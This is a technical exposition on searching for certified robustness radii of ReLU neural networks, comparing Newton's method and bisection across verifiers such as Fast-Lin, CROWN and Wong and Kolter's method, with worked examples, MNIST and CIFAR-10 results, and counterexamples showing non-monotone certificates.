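Deriving J′(ε) by hand would require tracking how ε affects every limit and slope. Automatic differentiation does this in software by recording the elementary operations that produced J and applying the chain rule to each. For this to work, the program must treat ε as a variable from the start, including in the limits. The derivative may not exist at a few radii, for example where an entry of ν̂₁ changes sign and the curve has a corner. The software returns the slope of one side there, which is enough to take a step.

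In a sufficiently small ball no ReLU can switch, so J near ε = 0 is the worst margin of a linear function. Its slope there is −‖v‖₁, where v holds the weights of that function. The first Newton step from ε = 0 therefore gives m / ‖v‖₁, the same radius as the formula for linear classifiers. Later steps correct this estimate for the ReLUs that can switch in larger balls.

### A worked example

If a two-class classifier with one numerical input x has margin 0.5 + max(0, x), its margin at x = 1 is 1.5. Within radius ε of x = 1, the value going into the ReLU ranges from ℓ = 1 − ε to u = 1 + ε. Up to ε = 1, the ReLU is always on, so the lowest margin is 1.5 − ε.

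Beyond ε = 1 the ReLU is uncertain. A larger output helps the margin, so the bound uses the lower line y = αz with

α = u / (u − ℓ) = (1 + ε) / (2ε)

In the backward pass, the entry for the ReLU is −α, and the same number reaches the input as ν̂₁. The terms of J are then 0.5 from the constant, α from the value at x = 1 and −εα from the perturbation. The last term of the general formula is zero because the entry is negative. Adding them gives

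J(ε) = 0.5 + α(1 − ε) = 0.5 + (1 − ε²) / (2ε)

The slope is −1 up to ε = 1 and −1/2 − 1/(2ε²) beyond it. Starting from zero, Newton's method takes these steps:

| ε | J(ε) | J′(ε) | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.0833 | −0.7222 | 1.6154 |
| 1.6154 | 0.0018 | −0.6916 | 1.6180 |

The zero of J is (1 + √5) / 2, or about 1.618034, and the third step of Newton's method comes within 0.0000012 of it. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 2 needs 21 tests to make its bracket that narrow. Newton's method needs three evaluations of J and its slope, plus a final evaluation to check the result.

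The second row shows the indirect effects of the radius. At ε = 1.5, α is 0.8333, so the explicit term alone would give a slope of −0.8333. The actual slope is −0.7222 because α falls as the radius grows. A program that treated ν̂₁ as a constant would step to 1.6 instead of 1.6154, so in this case it would still make progress, but more slowly.

All the radii in the table are certified because J is convex and decreasing. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so a tangent drawn from a certified radius reaches zero no later than the curve does. Starting from too large a radius also works here. At ε = 2, J is −0.25 with a slope of −0.625, so the next radius is 1.6, which is certified.

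The true margin is at least 0.5 for every input, so no perturbation changes this prediction, and the exact radius is infinite. The certified radius is finite only because the fixed choice of α makes the bound loose, since the triangle itself already requires the ReLU's output to be at least 0. With α = 0, the formula gives J = 0.5 for every ε above 1, which certifies all radii. Newton's method found the zero of J almost exactly, and greater precision would not have brought the result closer to the true distance.

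### Overshooting, backtracking and the final check

When J curves downwards, a tangent can lead past the largest certified radius. The classifier with margin 2 + x − 7 · max(0, x − 1) has J(0) = 2 and a slope of −1 there, so the first Newton step goes to ε = 2. The linear formula in the first section guaranteed this same radius, but evaluating J there shows that the guarantee is false, since J(2) = 9 − 12 = −3.

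Backtracking deals with this by shortening a step that went too far. In one simple version, the search halves the step until J at the new radius is no longer negative:

1. From ε = 0, the full step leads to 2, where J is −3. Half the step leads to 1, where J is 1, so the search moves to 1.
2. From ε = 1, the slope is still −1 and the full step leads to 2 again. Half the step leads to 1.5, where J is 0, so the search moves to 1.5 and stops.

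Every radius that this version keeps has passed the certificate. Without backtracking, Newton's method would also have reached 1.5 in this example, because the curve is a straight line between 1.5 and 2. But on a smooth curve that bends downwards throughout, the method without backtracking approaches the zero from above, so every radius after the first step is slightly too large. If it stops at a small tolerance, it returns a radius that the certificate does not cover.

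For this reason, the search must evaluate J again at the radius it returns. The guarantee requires J(ε) ≥ 0 at that radius, but the update formula only predicts where J will reach zero, using its value and slope at another point. If the check fails, the search can reduce the radius slightly and check again, or return the largest radius that has already passed. It should also round the result down. In the worked example, J at the final radius is about 0.0000008, and single-precision rounding errors in a large network could be larger than that. Leaving a small positive margin protects against these errors and barely reduces the radius.

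The basic update can fail even when J is monotone. Take the classifier with margin 0.5 + max(0, x) again, at the input x = −1. The ReLU stays off up to ε = 1, so J remains at 0.5 and its slope is zero. Beyond that radius, J follows the same curve as before and reaches zero at 1.618. A search that starts from ε = 0 divides by zero and never reaches that point. An exactly flat start is unlikely in a network with many active ReLUs, but a slope close to zero makes the next radius far too large. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a search can cap the radius at 1, since an ℓ∞ ball of that size contains every valid image. Bisection avoids both the division by zero and the overshoot because it uses only the sign of J.

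### Several rival classes

For a digit classifier, the certificate must hold for all nine rival classes. The limits on the hidden layers don't depend on the rival, so a program computes them once per radius. It then runs the final backward pass with a different c for each rival, and can process all nine together as the columns of a matrix. The radius is certified if the lowest of the nine resulting values is at least zero.

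The rival with the lowest worst margin can change during the search. In the linear example from the first section, two rivals have worst margins of 2 − 4ε and 1.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0, the second rival has the lower margin, and a Newton step on that margin gives ε = 0.75. At this radius, the first rival's margin is −1, so certification fails. A Newton step on the first rival's margin then gives the correct radius, 0.5.

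The search can avoid the detour by computing a separate step for each rival and taking the shortest. Here the steps are 0.5 and 0.75, so the search moves directly to 0.5. If J is convex and decreasing for every rival, the radius also stays certified throughout, because no rival's step can go past the zero of that rival's J. This requires computing nine slopes instead of one.

### Radii on MNIST

Wong and Kolter used Newton's method with backtracking to compute a certified radius for each MNIST test image on two versions of a small convolutional network. They trained one version in the usual way and the other to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. The search took five to six Newton steps per image. For correctly classified images, the certified radius was around 0.007 under standard training and around 0.1 under robust training. Misclassified images tended to have smaller radii. On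 a scale of 256 grey levels, 0.007 is a change of fewer than two levels per pixel, and 0.1 is a change of about 25.

The robust training computes the loss from the certificate's lower bounds on the margins at ε = 0.1, instead of from the ordinary scores, and adjusts the weights to raise those bounds. This pushes J strongly toward positive values at 0.1 and much less so at larger radii. Wong and Kolter therefore describe a radius of about 0.1 as expected.

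The ratio between the two radii is about 14, but the distance to the decision boundary probably did not grow that much. Training on J can raise it in two ways, by moving the boundary away from the images or by making the bound tighter, for example by leaving fewer ReLUs uncertain. The figures that Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provably robust neural networks*, published with their code show that the bound did become much tighter. They compare the error that an attack achieves at radius 0.1 with the robust error, which counts every image that the network misclassifies or that the certificate fails to cover:

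| Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Robust | 1.8% | 4.1% | 5.8% |

The attack is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps towards a wrong prediction while staying within the allowed radius. Under standard training, it left 18.3% of the images correctly classified, and the certificate covered none of those. Under robust training, the attack and the certificate together left only 1.7% of the test set unresolved. The attack results also show that the decision boundary moved, since most images had an adversarial example within 0.1 under standard training and very few did under robust training.

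The exact distances Carlini and colleagues found on their ordinary MNIST network averaged about 0.04, several times the 0.007 that Wong and Kolter certified. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and that average covers all nine wrong digits instead of the nearest. But it also suggests that the 0.007 radius reflects the looseness of the bound as much as the network's sensitivity to perturbations.

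### The released code and the cost of a step

Wong and Kolter's public GitHub repository, hosted under the locuslab account, lists code for finding minimum distances to the decision boundary among its examples. The documentation doesn't specify the search method, so it doesn't confirm that the code uses Newton's method with backtracking. Version 0.2 reproduces the paper's results, according to the documentation, and version 0.4 added perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm.

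The repository does document the parts needed for such a search. A class called DualNetBounds takes a network, an input and a radius, and computes the limits on every layer. Its function g returns the lower bound for any vector c. An option restricts the perturbed input to values between 0 and 1, which excludes impossible images and never loosens the bound for a given set of limits. The repository also includes code that solves the original linear program exactly, so a user can measure how much the fixed choice of α loosens the bound on a small network.

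Newton's method needs five or six steps, while bisection on the interval from 0 to 1 takes 14 tests to reach a tolerance of 0.0001. But each Newton step takes more computation because it requires the slope as well as the value. Automatic differentiation typically takes a few times as long as the evaluation and has to keep the intermediate results in memory. Backtracking adds more evaluations. The two methods may therefore require similar amounts of computation at the precision that most comparisons need. Weng and colleagues, who derived the same procedure for the layer limits in a different way, chose binary search.

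## Binary search on fast linear bounds, 2018 to 2019

Weng and colleagues' method, Fast-Lin, uses only matrix multiplication to compute a lower bound on the margin for a given radius. It then uses binary search to look for the largest radius at which the bound is still positive. The method needs neither derivatives nor an optimisation solver. It computed certified radii for networks with more than 10,000 ReLUs in about a minute or less per image on a single processor core.

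### Two parallel lines around each ReLU

Suppose that the value z going into an uncertain ReLU lies between ℓ and u, and write s = u / (u − ℓ). Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two lines with the same slope:

s · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ s · (z − ℓ)

For ℓ = −1 and u = 1, the lines are z/2 and (z + 1)/2. The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the previous section. The lower line passes through the origin and is negative when z is negative, so the strip between the lines contains points outside the triangle. The strip's area is |ℓ|u, twice that of the triangle.

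The looser region makes the computation faster. As in Wong and Kolter's method, a ReLU's effect on the output determines which line replaces it, and an upper bound uses the opposite line from a lower bound. Since the two lines have the same slope, both bounds have the same coefficients on the input and differ only in their constants, so one set of matrix products gives both.

Once the replacement has reached the first layer, the bound is a linear function of the input, and its lowest value over the ball has a closed form:

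lower bound = ν + μ − ε‖a‖

Here a holds the coefficients on the input, and ‖a‖ is the dual norm from the formula for linear classifiers. The number ν is what the network would output at x if each uncertain ReLU multiplied its input by s. The number μ is zero or negative and combines the constants from the upper lines. Fast-Lin applies this formula to each hidden layer in turn to obtain the limits ℓ and u for the next one.

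The bound improves if the program first subtracts the rival's final weights from those of the predicted class and then bounds the margin as a single output. In the one-input classifier from the first section, this raises the certified radius from 1.125 to the exact value of 1.5.

### The same bound with a different search

Weng and colleagues point out that they compute the bounds on each layer in the same way as Wong and Kolter. Both methods use equal slopes, which Weng and colleagues chose for speed and Wong and Kolter justified differently. The methods differ only in the search for the radius, where Weng and colleagues use bisection instead of Newton's method.

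Newton's method requires the slope of the certificate function J, which depends on how the radius changes the limits of every hidden layer. Fast-Lin's code used Numpy and Numba, two Python libraries without automatic differentiation, so Weng and colleagues would have had to derive the slope by hand.

J can also have corners, such as the one that made Newton's method overshoot in the one-input classifier, but they don't affect binary search.

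With CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published later in 2018, J can have jumps as well as corners. CROWN drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. For each uncertain ReLU, the adaptive version uses the lower line y = z if u is larger than |ℓ| and y = 0 otherwise, because that leaves the smaller region. In the first hidden layer, the choice doesn't depend on the radius, because the midpoint between the limits stays fixed. In later layers the midpoint can move, and when a unit switches lines, J can jump in a way that can't be predicted from the derivative at a smaller radius.

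Binary search is also easier to run on many images at once, since every image can have the same number of tests and each test changes only one end of a bracket. Newton's method converges sooner for some images than for others, and needs backtracking for some.

The two searches probably require similar total computation, as the previous section explained. Newton's method locates the zero of J to more digits for the same work, but the extra digits don't bring it closer to the exact radius, which was two to three times as large on small networks. Binary search also works with any verifier that returns pass or fail. Weng and colleagues used it for both Fast-Lin and their linear-programming baselines, so the differences between those radii come from the verifiers, not the search.

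### From a starting guess to a radius

A binary search needs one radius that can be certified and one that can't. An attack can supply the second, but attacks are often slower than computing the bound. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended Fast-Lin to convolutional networks. On one four-layer MNIST network, its ℓ∞ attack took 22 seconds per image and its verifier took 1.7 seconds. With a fast verifier, the search can instead start from a small radius and double it until certification fails.

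Fast-Lin's algorithm starts at a chosen radius, increases it after a positive bound and decreases it otherwise. It stops when it reaches the desired accuracy or an iteration limit, which was 15 in the experiments. Boopathy and colleagues describe the same bisection in words for CNN-Cert. Since CNN-Cert includes Fast-Lin and CROWN as special cases, the same search works with CROWN's bounds.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule in full. Their verifier, MaxLin, handles networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Its search has these steps:

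1. Set the bracket to run from 0 to 1 and the test radius to 0.005.
2. Compute the bounds at the test radius.
3. After a pass, move the lower end of the bracket to the test radius. The next test radius is twice the current one or the midpoint of the bracket, whichever is smaller.
4. After a failure, move the upper end to the test radius. The next test radius is half the current one or the midpoint, whichever is larger.
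5. After 15 tests, return the current test radius.

If the certificate holds up to 0.0308, the tests at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 pass and the test at 0.04 fails. The remaining 11 tests shrink the bracket from a width of 0.02 to about 0.00001. Because the search starts low, small radii get a finer bracket than large ones. If the certificate holds up to 0.0013, the final bracket is about 0.0000003 wide. If it holds up to 0.7, the search uses eight tests before it starts halving the bracket, and the final bracket is about 0.003 wide, much wider than the maximum of 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) that Xiao and colleagues state.

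Step 5 is flawed because the algorithm changes the radius after its last test and returns the new value untested. In the first example, the last test passes at 0.030791 and the algorithm returns 0.030796, which is still below 0.0308. But if the certificate held only up to 0.030793, all 15 tests would have the same results and the returned radius would be unproven. The error is at most half the width of the final bracket, far too small to affect the comparisons in the paper, but a certified radius is supposed to be proven. Returning the lower end of the bracket fixes the problem without further tests.

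Fast-Lin's pseudocode leaves the same point open, because it returns a variable that no earlier line sets.

### Certified, exact and attack radii on the same network

Weng and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units, small enough for Reluplex to find exact radii. They averaged the results over 100 correctly classified images, with a randomly chosen rival class for each. In ℓ∞ they found:

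| Method | Kind of radius | Average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | certified | 0.0309 | 0.003 s |
| Linear programs at every layer | certified | 0.0319 | 1.9 s |
| Reluplex | exact | 0.0777 | 38 s |
| Attack | attack | 0.0806 | not given |

The attack radius is 4% above the exact radius, while Fast-Lin's certified radius is 60% below it, so Fast-Lin's underestimate accounts for about 94% of the gap between the two. Earlier comparisons suggested the same pattern, but they combined results from different networks. Solving the linear programs raised the certified radius by only 3% and took about 600 times as long as Fast-Lin. With a third layer of 20 units, Fast-Lin certified 34% of the exact radius in 6 milliseconds, while Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image.

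Reluplex could not finish on larger networks, so only the certified and attack radii are available for them. CIFAR-10, the other dataset, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Attack radius | Ratio | Fast-Lin time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 0.16 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 | 1.1 s |
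| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 14 | 26 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 | 37 s |

On MNIST, the attack radius barely changes from two-layer to four-layer networks, but the certified radius falls by almost three quarters. This is probably because the bound gets looser with depth, since each layer's limits build on the errors of earlier layers.

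For the network with two layers of 1,024 units, a linear program gave a radius of 0.0339, 10% larger than Fast-Lin's, but took 20.8 seconds compared with Fast-Lin's 0.156. The program solved only the last step exactly and took its bounds on the hidden layers from Fast-Lin. On the three-layer network, Fast-Lin took 0.9 seconds to search against all nine other classes, no longer than against one, because the hidden-layer bounds are the same for every class. The linear program took about 50 seconds for one class and 227 for all nine.

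These averages overstate the radius certified for a typical image against all wrong classes, because a randomly chosen wrong class is usually not the closest one. On the three-layer MNIST network, the average radius falls from 0.0222 to 0.0181 when the certificate must cover all nine wrong classes.

Weng and colleagues' other method, Fast-Lip, bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin at x is m and it changes by at most L per unit of distance within radius ε, the prediction holds up to the smaller of m / L and ε. Increasing ε raises the cap on the result but makes more ReLUs uncertain, which raises L. In ℓ1, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 5.10 on the two-layer network, more than Fast-Lin's 3.88 and the linear program's 4.47. It did badly on deep networks. With seven layers on CIFAR-10, its ℓ∞ radius was 0.00008, compared with Fast-Lin's 0.00134.

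CROWN's adaptive lines modestly increased the certified radius. On a four-layer convolutional MNIST network, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0491 with adaptive lines and 0.0406 with Fast-Lin. Their program was also about four times as fast, because it worked with the convolutions directly instead of converting them into much larger matrices. The attack radius was 0.149, about three times the larger certified radius.

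An adaptive line can also make the bound worse for a particular input. For the classifier with margin 0.5 + max(0, x) from the previous section, the adaptive rule selects y = z at x = 1 and certifies a radius of 1.5, while Fast-Lin's parallel line certifies 1.618. At x = −1, however, the rule selects y = 0 and certifies every radius, while the parallel line again certifies only 1.618.

### The convex relaxation barrier

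Fast-Lin's strip is larger than the triangle, so a tighter calculation might recover some of the missing radius. Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They compared three ways of computing the bound:

- **Fixed lines:** Wong and Kolter's procedure, which gives the same bound as Fast-Lin.
- **Exact last step:** a linear program for the margin, with hidden-layer limits from the fixed lines.
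- **Exact throughout:** linear programs for the limits on every hidden unit as well. This gives the best bound possible when each ReLU has its own separate triangle.

They searched for the ℓ∞ radius of ten MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images on a range of networks, and found attack radii with projected gradient descent. They estimated that ten images on a network with 10,000 units require about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days on one machine at ten seconds per program. They used a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the paper's experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

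The average radii for a small convolutional network on MNIST were:

| Training | Fixed lines | Exact last step | Exact throughout | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |

Under standard training, solving everything exactly raised the certified radius by 26%, but the attack radius was still 2.8 times as large. The widest gap on MNIST was in a network with nine hidden layers of 500 units, trained on adversarial examples, where the median certified radius was 79% below the attack radius even with exact solving. For networks trained on the bound, the median gap was between 18% and 31%.

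Salman and colleagues searched to a tolerance of 0.00001 for the fixed lines, but only to 5% of the fixed-line radius for the slower linear programs. For 12 of the 27 trained MNIST networks, the average radius with the exact last step is 5% above the fixed-line average to within rounding, as in the second and third rows of the table. Each of these gains is probably one step of the search, not a measurement of how much the bound improved. The paper's description of the search is also incomplete. The stated rule, doubling the radius after a proof and halving it after a failure, would alternate forever between a passing radius and its double unless the search switched to midpoints. Neither problem affects the main result, since 5% is small compared with the remaining gaps.

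A better solver cannot close those gaps, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph for given bounds on its input. Salman and colleagues proved that the best value of the dual program equals the optimum of the relaxed problem, so solving the dual gives no tighter bound. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the ReLUs first, leads to the same value. Fast-Lin, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's method therefore cannot exceed this value, a limit that Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier.

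A small example shows where the loss arises. Two units both compute max(0, x), and the margin is 1 plus the first unit's output minus the second's. The outputs are always equal, so the margin is 1 for every x and the exact radius is infinite. Around x = 0, both units have input limits −ε and ε, and at x = 0 each triangle allows any output from 0 to ε/2. The relaxation can therefore give the first unit the output 0 and the second ε/2. The lowest margin is then 1 − ε/2, which reaches zero at a radius of 2. Fast-Lin and an exact solution of the linear program both give this value.

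### Verifiers beyond the barrier

Branch and bound removes the loss in this example with a single split. If x is positive, both units are on, and if x is negative, both are off. The margin is 1 in either case. Salman and colleagues' second experiment shows how much case-splitting can add on a real network, an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on adversarial examples. At radius 0.1, the fixed lines left 71% of test images without a proof of robustness, and exact solving of the relaxation left 62%. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program, with an hour per image, left 34%, so case-splitting settled many images that no method below the barrier could. Some images remained unsettled, because the attack found adversarial examples for only 16%.

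Salman and colleagues suggested combining such splits with convex relaxations. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2023, does this with fast linear bounds. It also optimises the slope of each lower line between 0 and 1, whereas CROWN sets it to either 0 or 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link several units. In the example above, the constraint that the two outputs are equal would be enough. In the worst case, the number of these constraints grows exponentially, and Xiao and colleagues note that these methods cannot verify large models even with a day per input. Semidefinite relaxations describe each ReLU with a quadratic constraint, which lets them capture interactions between units in the same layer. They are not always tighter than the triangle relaxation, which can give a better bound for a layer with a single unit.

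Bounds below the barrier could still be improved for layers other than ReLUs. On a five-layer MNIST network with max-pooling, Xiao and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0129 with CNN-Cert's lines and 0.0271 with MaxLin's. Both took about eight minutes per image. MaxLin chooses its lines for a pooling unit using only the limits of the values the unit pools, so it stays below the barrier, and the doubling came from a better choice of lines. Xiao and colleagues also report that MaxLin certified more images than α,β-CROWN, in less time, on benchmark networks with max-pooling. Branch and bound has to bound every case it creates, so a loose bound on the pooling layers can leave it with more cases than it can finish.

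## When a larger radius passes and a smaller one fails

When a certificate fails at one radius, bisection discards all larger radii on the assumption that they would fail too. Wong and Kolter state this assumption when they call their certificate monotone in ε, but they don't prove it. The true worst margin is monotone, and so is the bound from an exactly solved linear program with suitable limits on each unit. The certificate Wong and Kolter compute is not always monotone, because a fixed rule sets its slopes.

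### Two bounds that cannot recover

The true worst margin never rises with the radius, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

The same argument works for the linear program built from triangles if the limits are nested, that is, if each unit's interval from ℓ to u at a radius r lies inside its interval at any larger radius R. A wider interval contains more of the ReLU's graph, so its triangle contains the triangle of the narrower interval. If a unit is always on or always off at r, its region is a piece of the graph, which also lies inside the triangle at R. Every solution that the program allows at r is therefore allowed at R, so the lowest margin at R cannot be higher than at r.

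Interval arithmetic always gives nested limits. *An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler* calls this property inclusion isotony, meaning that if one input box contains another, its output box contains the other's output box. Applying the triangle argument one layer at a time shows that limits from exactly solved linear programs are also nested. Fast linear bounds may give limits that are not nested.

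### A certificate that fails and then passes

Consider a two-class classifier with one input number and the margin

0.02 + max(0, x) − x/4

at the input x = −1. In a network with one hidden layer, a second unit can supply the last term, because −x/4 equals 2.5 − max(0, x + 10)/4 for every x above −10. That unit is always on up to radius 9, so it needs no relaxation there. The margin is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.02. No perturbation of any size changes the prediction, and the exact radius is infinite.

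The unit max(0, x) becomes uncertain when ε exceeds 1. Its limits are ℓ = −1 − ε and u = ε − 1, so the parallel lines of Weng and colleagues have slope

s = (ε − 1) / (2ε)

A larger output from this unit raises the margin, so the bound uses the lower line, sx. The margin becomes 0.02 + (s − 1/4)x, a linear function whose lowest value is at one end of the ball. Below ε = 2, s is less than 1/4 and the lowest value is at the right end. Above ε = 2, it is at the left end. The certificate function is

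- J(ε) = 0.02 + (1 − ε)/4 up to ε = 1
- J(ε) = 0.02 − (0.75 − ε/4 − 1/(2ε)) from 1 to 2
- J(ε) = 0.02 − (ε/4 − 1/4 − 1/(2ε)) from 2 to 9

| ε | Slope s | J(ε) | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | unit off | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 1 | unit off | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | −0.022 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | −0.155 | 0.020 |

The certificate passes up to about 1.097, fails until 1.823, passes again until 2.054, and fails at every larger radius.

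The certificate succeeds again at the larger radius because the slope of the lower line depends on the radius. At ε = 1.5, the line allows an output as low as 0.083 when x = 0.5, although the unit's real output is 0.5, and the margin at that point is −0.022. At ε = 2, the line is steeper and requires an output of at least 0.125 at the same x, which raises the margin there to 0.02. The larger ball's relaxation therefore excludes the point that caused the failure in the smaller one. At negative x, a steeper line allows lower outputs, which makes the certificate fail at every radius above 2.054. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes a related comparison at a single radius. The parallelogram between the two lines has a smaller area than the interval method's box, but it allows negative outputs that the box excludes, so neither region contains the other.

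The full linear program requires the output to be at least 0 and at least x at every radius, so its lowest margin is 0.02 at every radius from 1 to 9. Beyond 9, the second unit also becomes uncertain, and the program's bound falls to zero at about 9.18. The program passes at every radius up to that point, though it also fails to certify an infinite radius.

The gap appears only when the true worst margin is small. Replacing 0.02 with any constant from 0 to 0.042 gives the same pattern, while a constant of 0.043 or more keeps J positive up to 2. For comparison, the margin at the input is 0.27.

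The counterexample applies to several verifiers. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists four methods that use these parallel lines: Wong and Kolter's, Fast-Lin, Neurify and DeepZ. DeepZ propagates zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides), so the counterexample also covers this kind of zonotope bound.

Solving the final step exactly does not remove the problem if the limits come from parallel lines. Suppose the network computes the margin above as an internal value h, passes it to a second hidden layer, and outputs a new margin of 0.01 + h − max(0, h). Since h is never below 0.02, the new margin is always 0.01. At ε = 1.414, the parallel lines give h a lower limit of −0.023, so the unit max(0, h) counts as uncertain and the linear program's lowest margin is about −0.011. At ε = 2, the lower limit is 0.02, so the unit is always on and the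 program gives 0.01. The program fails at the smaller radius and passes at the larger one because the limits at the smaller radius do not lie within those at the larger one. Salman and colleagues' "exact last step" method uses limits of this kind.

### What the searches return

The radius that a search finds for the first classifier depends on where the search starts:

| Search | Decisive test | Final radius |
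|---|---|---|
| Bisection from 0 to 3 | 1.5 fails | 1.097 |
| Bisection from 0 to 4 | 2 passes | 2.054 |
| Doubling from 0.3, then bisection | 1.2 fails | 1.097 |
| Doubling from 0.25, then bisection | 2 passes | 2.054 |

The certificate fails at both 3 and 4, so each bisection starts from a bracket that looks valid.

Newton's method has the same difficulty. From ε = 0 it steps to 1.08 and then settles at 1.097. From ε = 1.5 the certificate is negative but rising, so the tangent leads upwards to 2.28. The next step goes back to 2.047, which passes, and the method settles at 2.054. Between 1 and 2 the slope is

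J′(ε) = 1/4 − 1/(2ε²)

which is zero at √2, about 1.414, so Newton's method has no next step from there.

Every radius in the intervals ending near 1.097 and 2.054 has a valid proof. Each proof uses only the value of J at that radius, so it doesn't depend on monotonicity. A pass at 2 also proves robustness at 1.5, where the certificate fails, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The average radii that Weng and colleagues and others reported are still lower bounds on the exact distances. Without monotonicity, though, the radius a search finds may not be the largest one the certificate covers.

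A counterexample at one radius rules out all larger radii, but a failure to certify does not. Bisection with a complete verifier is therefore safe as long as every query ends in a proof or a counterexample.

### CROWN, DeepPoly and optimised slopes

If the slope of every lower line stays fixed as the radius grows, the certificate is monotone. The region between a fixed lower line and the top side of the triangle can only expand as the limits widen, so the argument for the linear program also applies here. The limits are also nested if the program computes them with the same fixed slopes.

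CROWN meets this condition in a network with one hidden layer, where its choice between the lines y = 0 and y = z does not depend on the radius. In the counterexample, CROWN always uses y = 0 and certifies every radius up to 1.08, but it does not certify the two larger radii that the parallel lines can.

Restricting inputs to a valid range can make the choice depend on the radius. Suppose that x cannot go below −2, just as a pixel value cannot go below 0. Let the input be −0.5 and the margin be 0.6 + max(0, x) − 0.75x. An always-active unit again supplies the last term. The true margin is always at least 0.6. If the verifier uses the restricted range to compute its limits, CROWN's rule selects y = 0 up to ε = 2.5, and the bound falls to zero at ε = 1.3. Beyond ε = 2.5, the rule selects y = x, and the bound jumps from −0.9 to 0.1 and stays there. CROWN therefore fails between 1.3 and 2.5 but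 passes at every radius above 2.5.

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying effect in DeepPoly, a verifier that uses the same adaptive lines. DeepPoly allows a ReLU to output 0 at x = 1 when the input range is −2 to 1, but not when it is −2 to 3. Yang and colleagues report finding such cases in their experiments. The two ranges are not balls around one input, but the restricted classifier above produces exactly these ranges at radii 1.5 and 3.5.

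One paper still used binary search to find the largest radii that DeepPoly and a refinement of it could verify. On three images and seven MNIST networks, the refinement gave a larger radius in all 21 cases, for example 0.047 instead of 0.034. In some of these cases, the search may have missed a larger radius that DeepPoly could verify, because DeepPoly failed at a smaller radius that the search tried first.

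The closest evidence for verifiers that optimise their slopes comes from branch and bound. Splitting a ReLU into an "on" and an "off" case shrinks the problem, so the bound should improve or stay the same. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this holds in α,β-CROWN on five networks. Depending on the network, 96.6% to 99.9% of individual splits did not worsen the bound, and 72.3% to 98.8% of complete paths through the search tree had no split that worsened it. Ren and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the changing slopes, and note that the triangle relaxation avoids them because each split produces a subset of the previous region.

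They then used exponential and binary search along these nearly monotone paths, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. A wrong guess there slows the search, whereas a wrong guess in a search over radii can make it miss part of the answer.

No one seems to have published an example of CROWN, DeepPoly, a zonotope verifier or an optimised-slope verifier failing at one radius and passing at a larger one around the same input. No one seems to have measured how often this happens on trained networks either. Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that it is uncommon, but they come from splits, which change one unit at a time, while a larger radius can change the limits of every unit.

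### Optimising the slopes

The most direct remedy is to optimise the slopes, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) does, instead of setting them by a fixed rule. In the counterexample, a slope of 1/4 cancels the term −x/4 and gives J = 0.02 at every radius from 1 to 9.

With given limits, the best slopes reach the optimum of the linear program, which is monotone when the limits are nested. An optimiser that stops after a limited number of steps may not reach that optimum. The search can save the slopes that passed at the largest radius so far and try them again at other radii. If it also reuses the slopes that produced the limits, the saved slopes pass at every smaller radius.

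Combining the linear limits with interval limits does not restore monotonicity. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* describes an algorithm, IBP-Lin, that keeps the tighter of the two for each unit, so the extra computation never worsens the result at a given radius. In the two-layer example, however, the interval method's lower limit for h at ε = 1.414 is −0.084, looser than the linear limit of −0.023, so the algorithm keeps −0.023 and the gap remains.

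### Scanning a grid

A search can also test a grid of radii up to an attack radius, instead of discarding all larger radii after one failure. If the bound is fast to compute, a program can test the whole grid in one batch and then bisect between the largest radius that passes and the next one on the grid.

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses such a scan with exact solvers. It tests 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4 in steps of 0.02, then moves inwards from both sides of the transition in steps of 0.002. The scan is meant to collect test cases near the transition with a manageable amount of computation, but the same pattern of radii would also reveal where a fast certificate fails at one radius and passes at a larger one.

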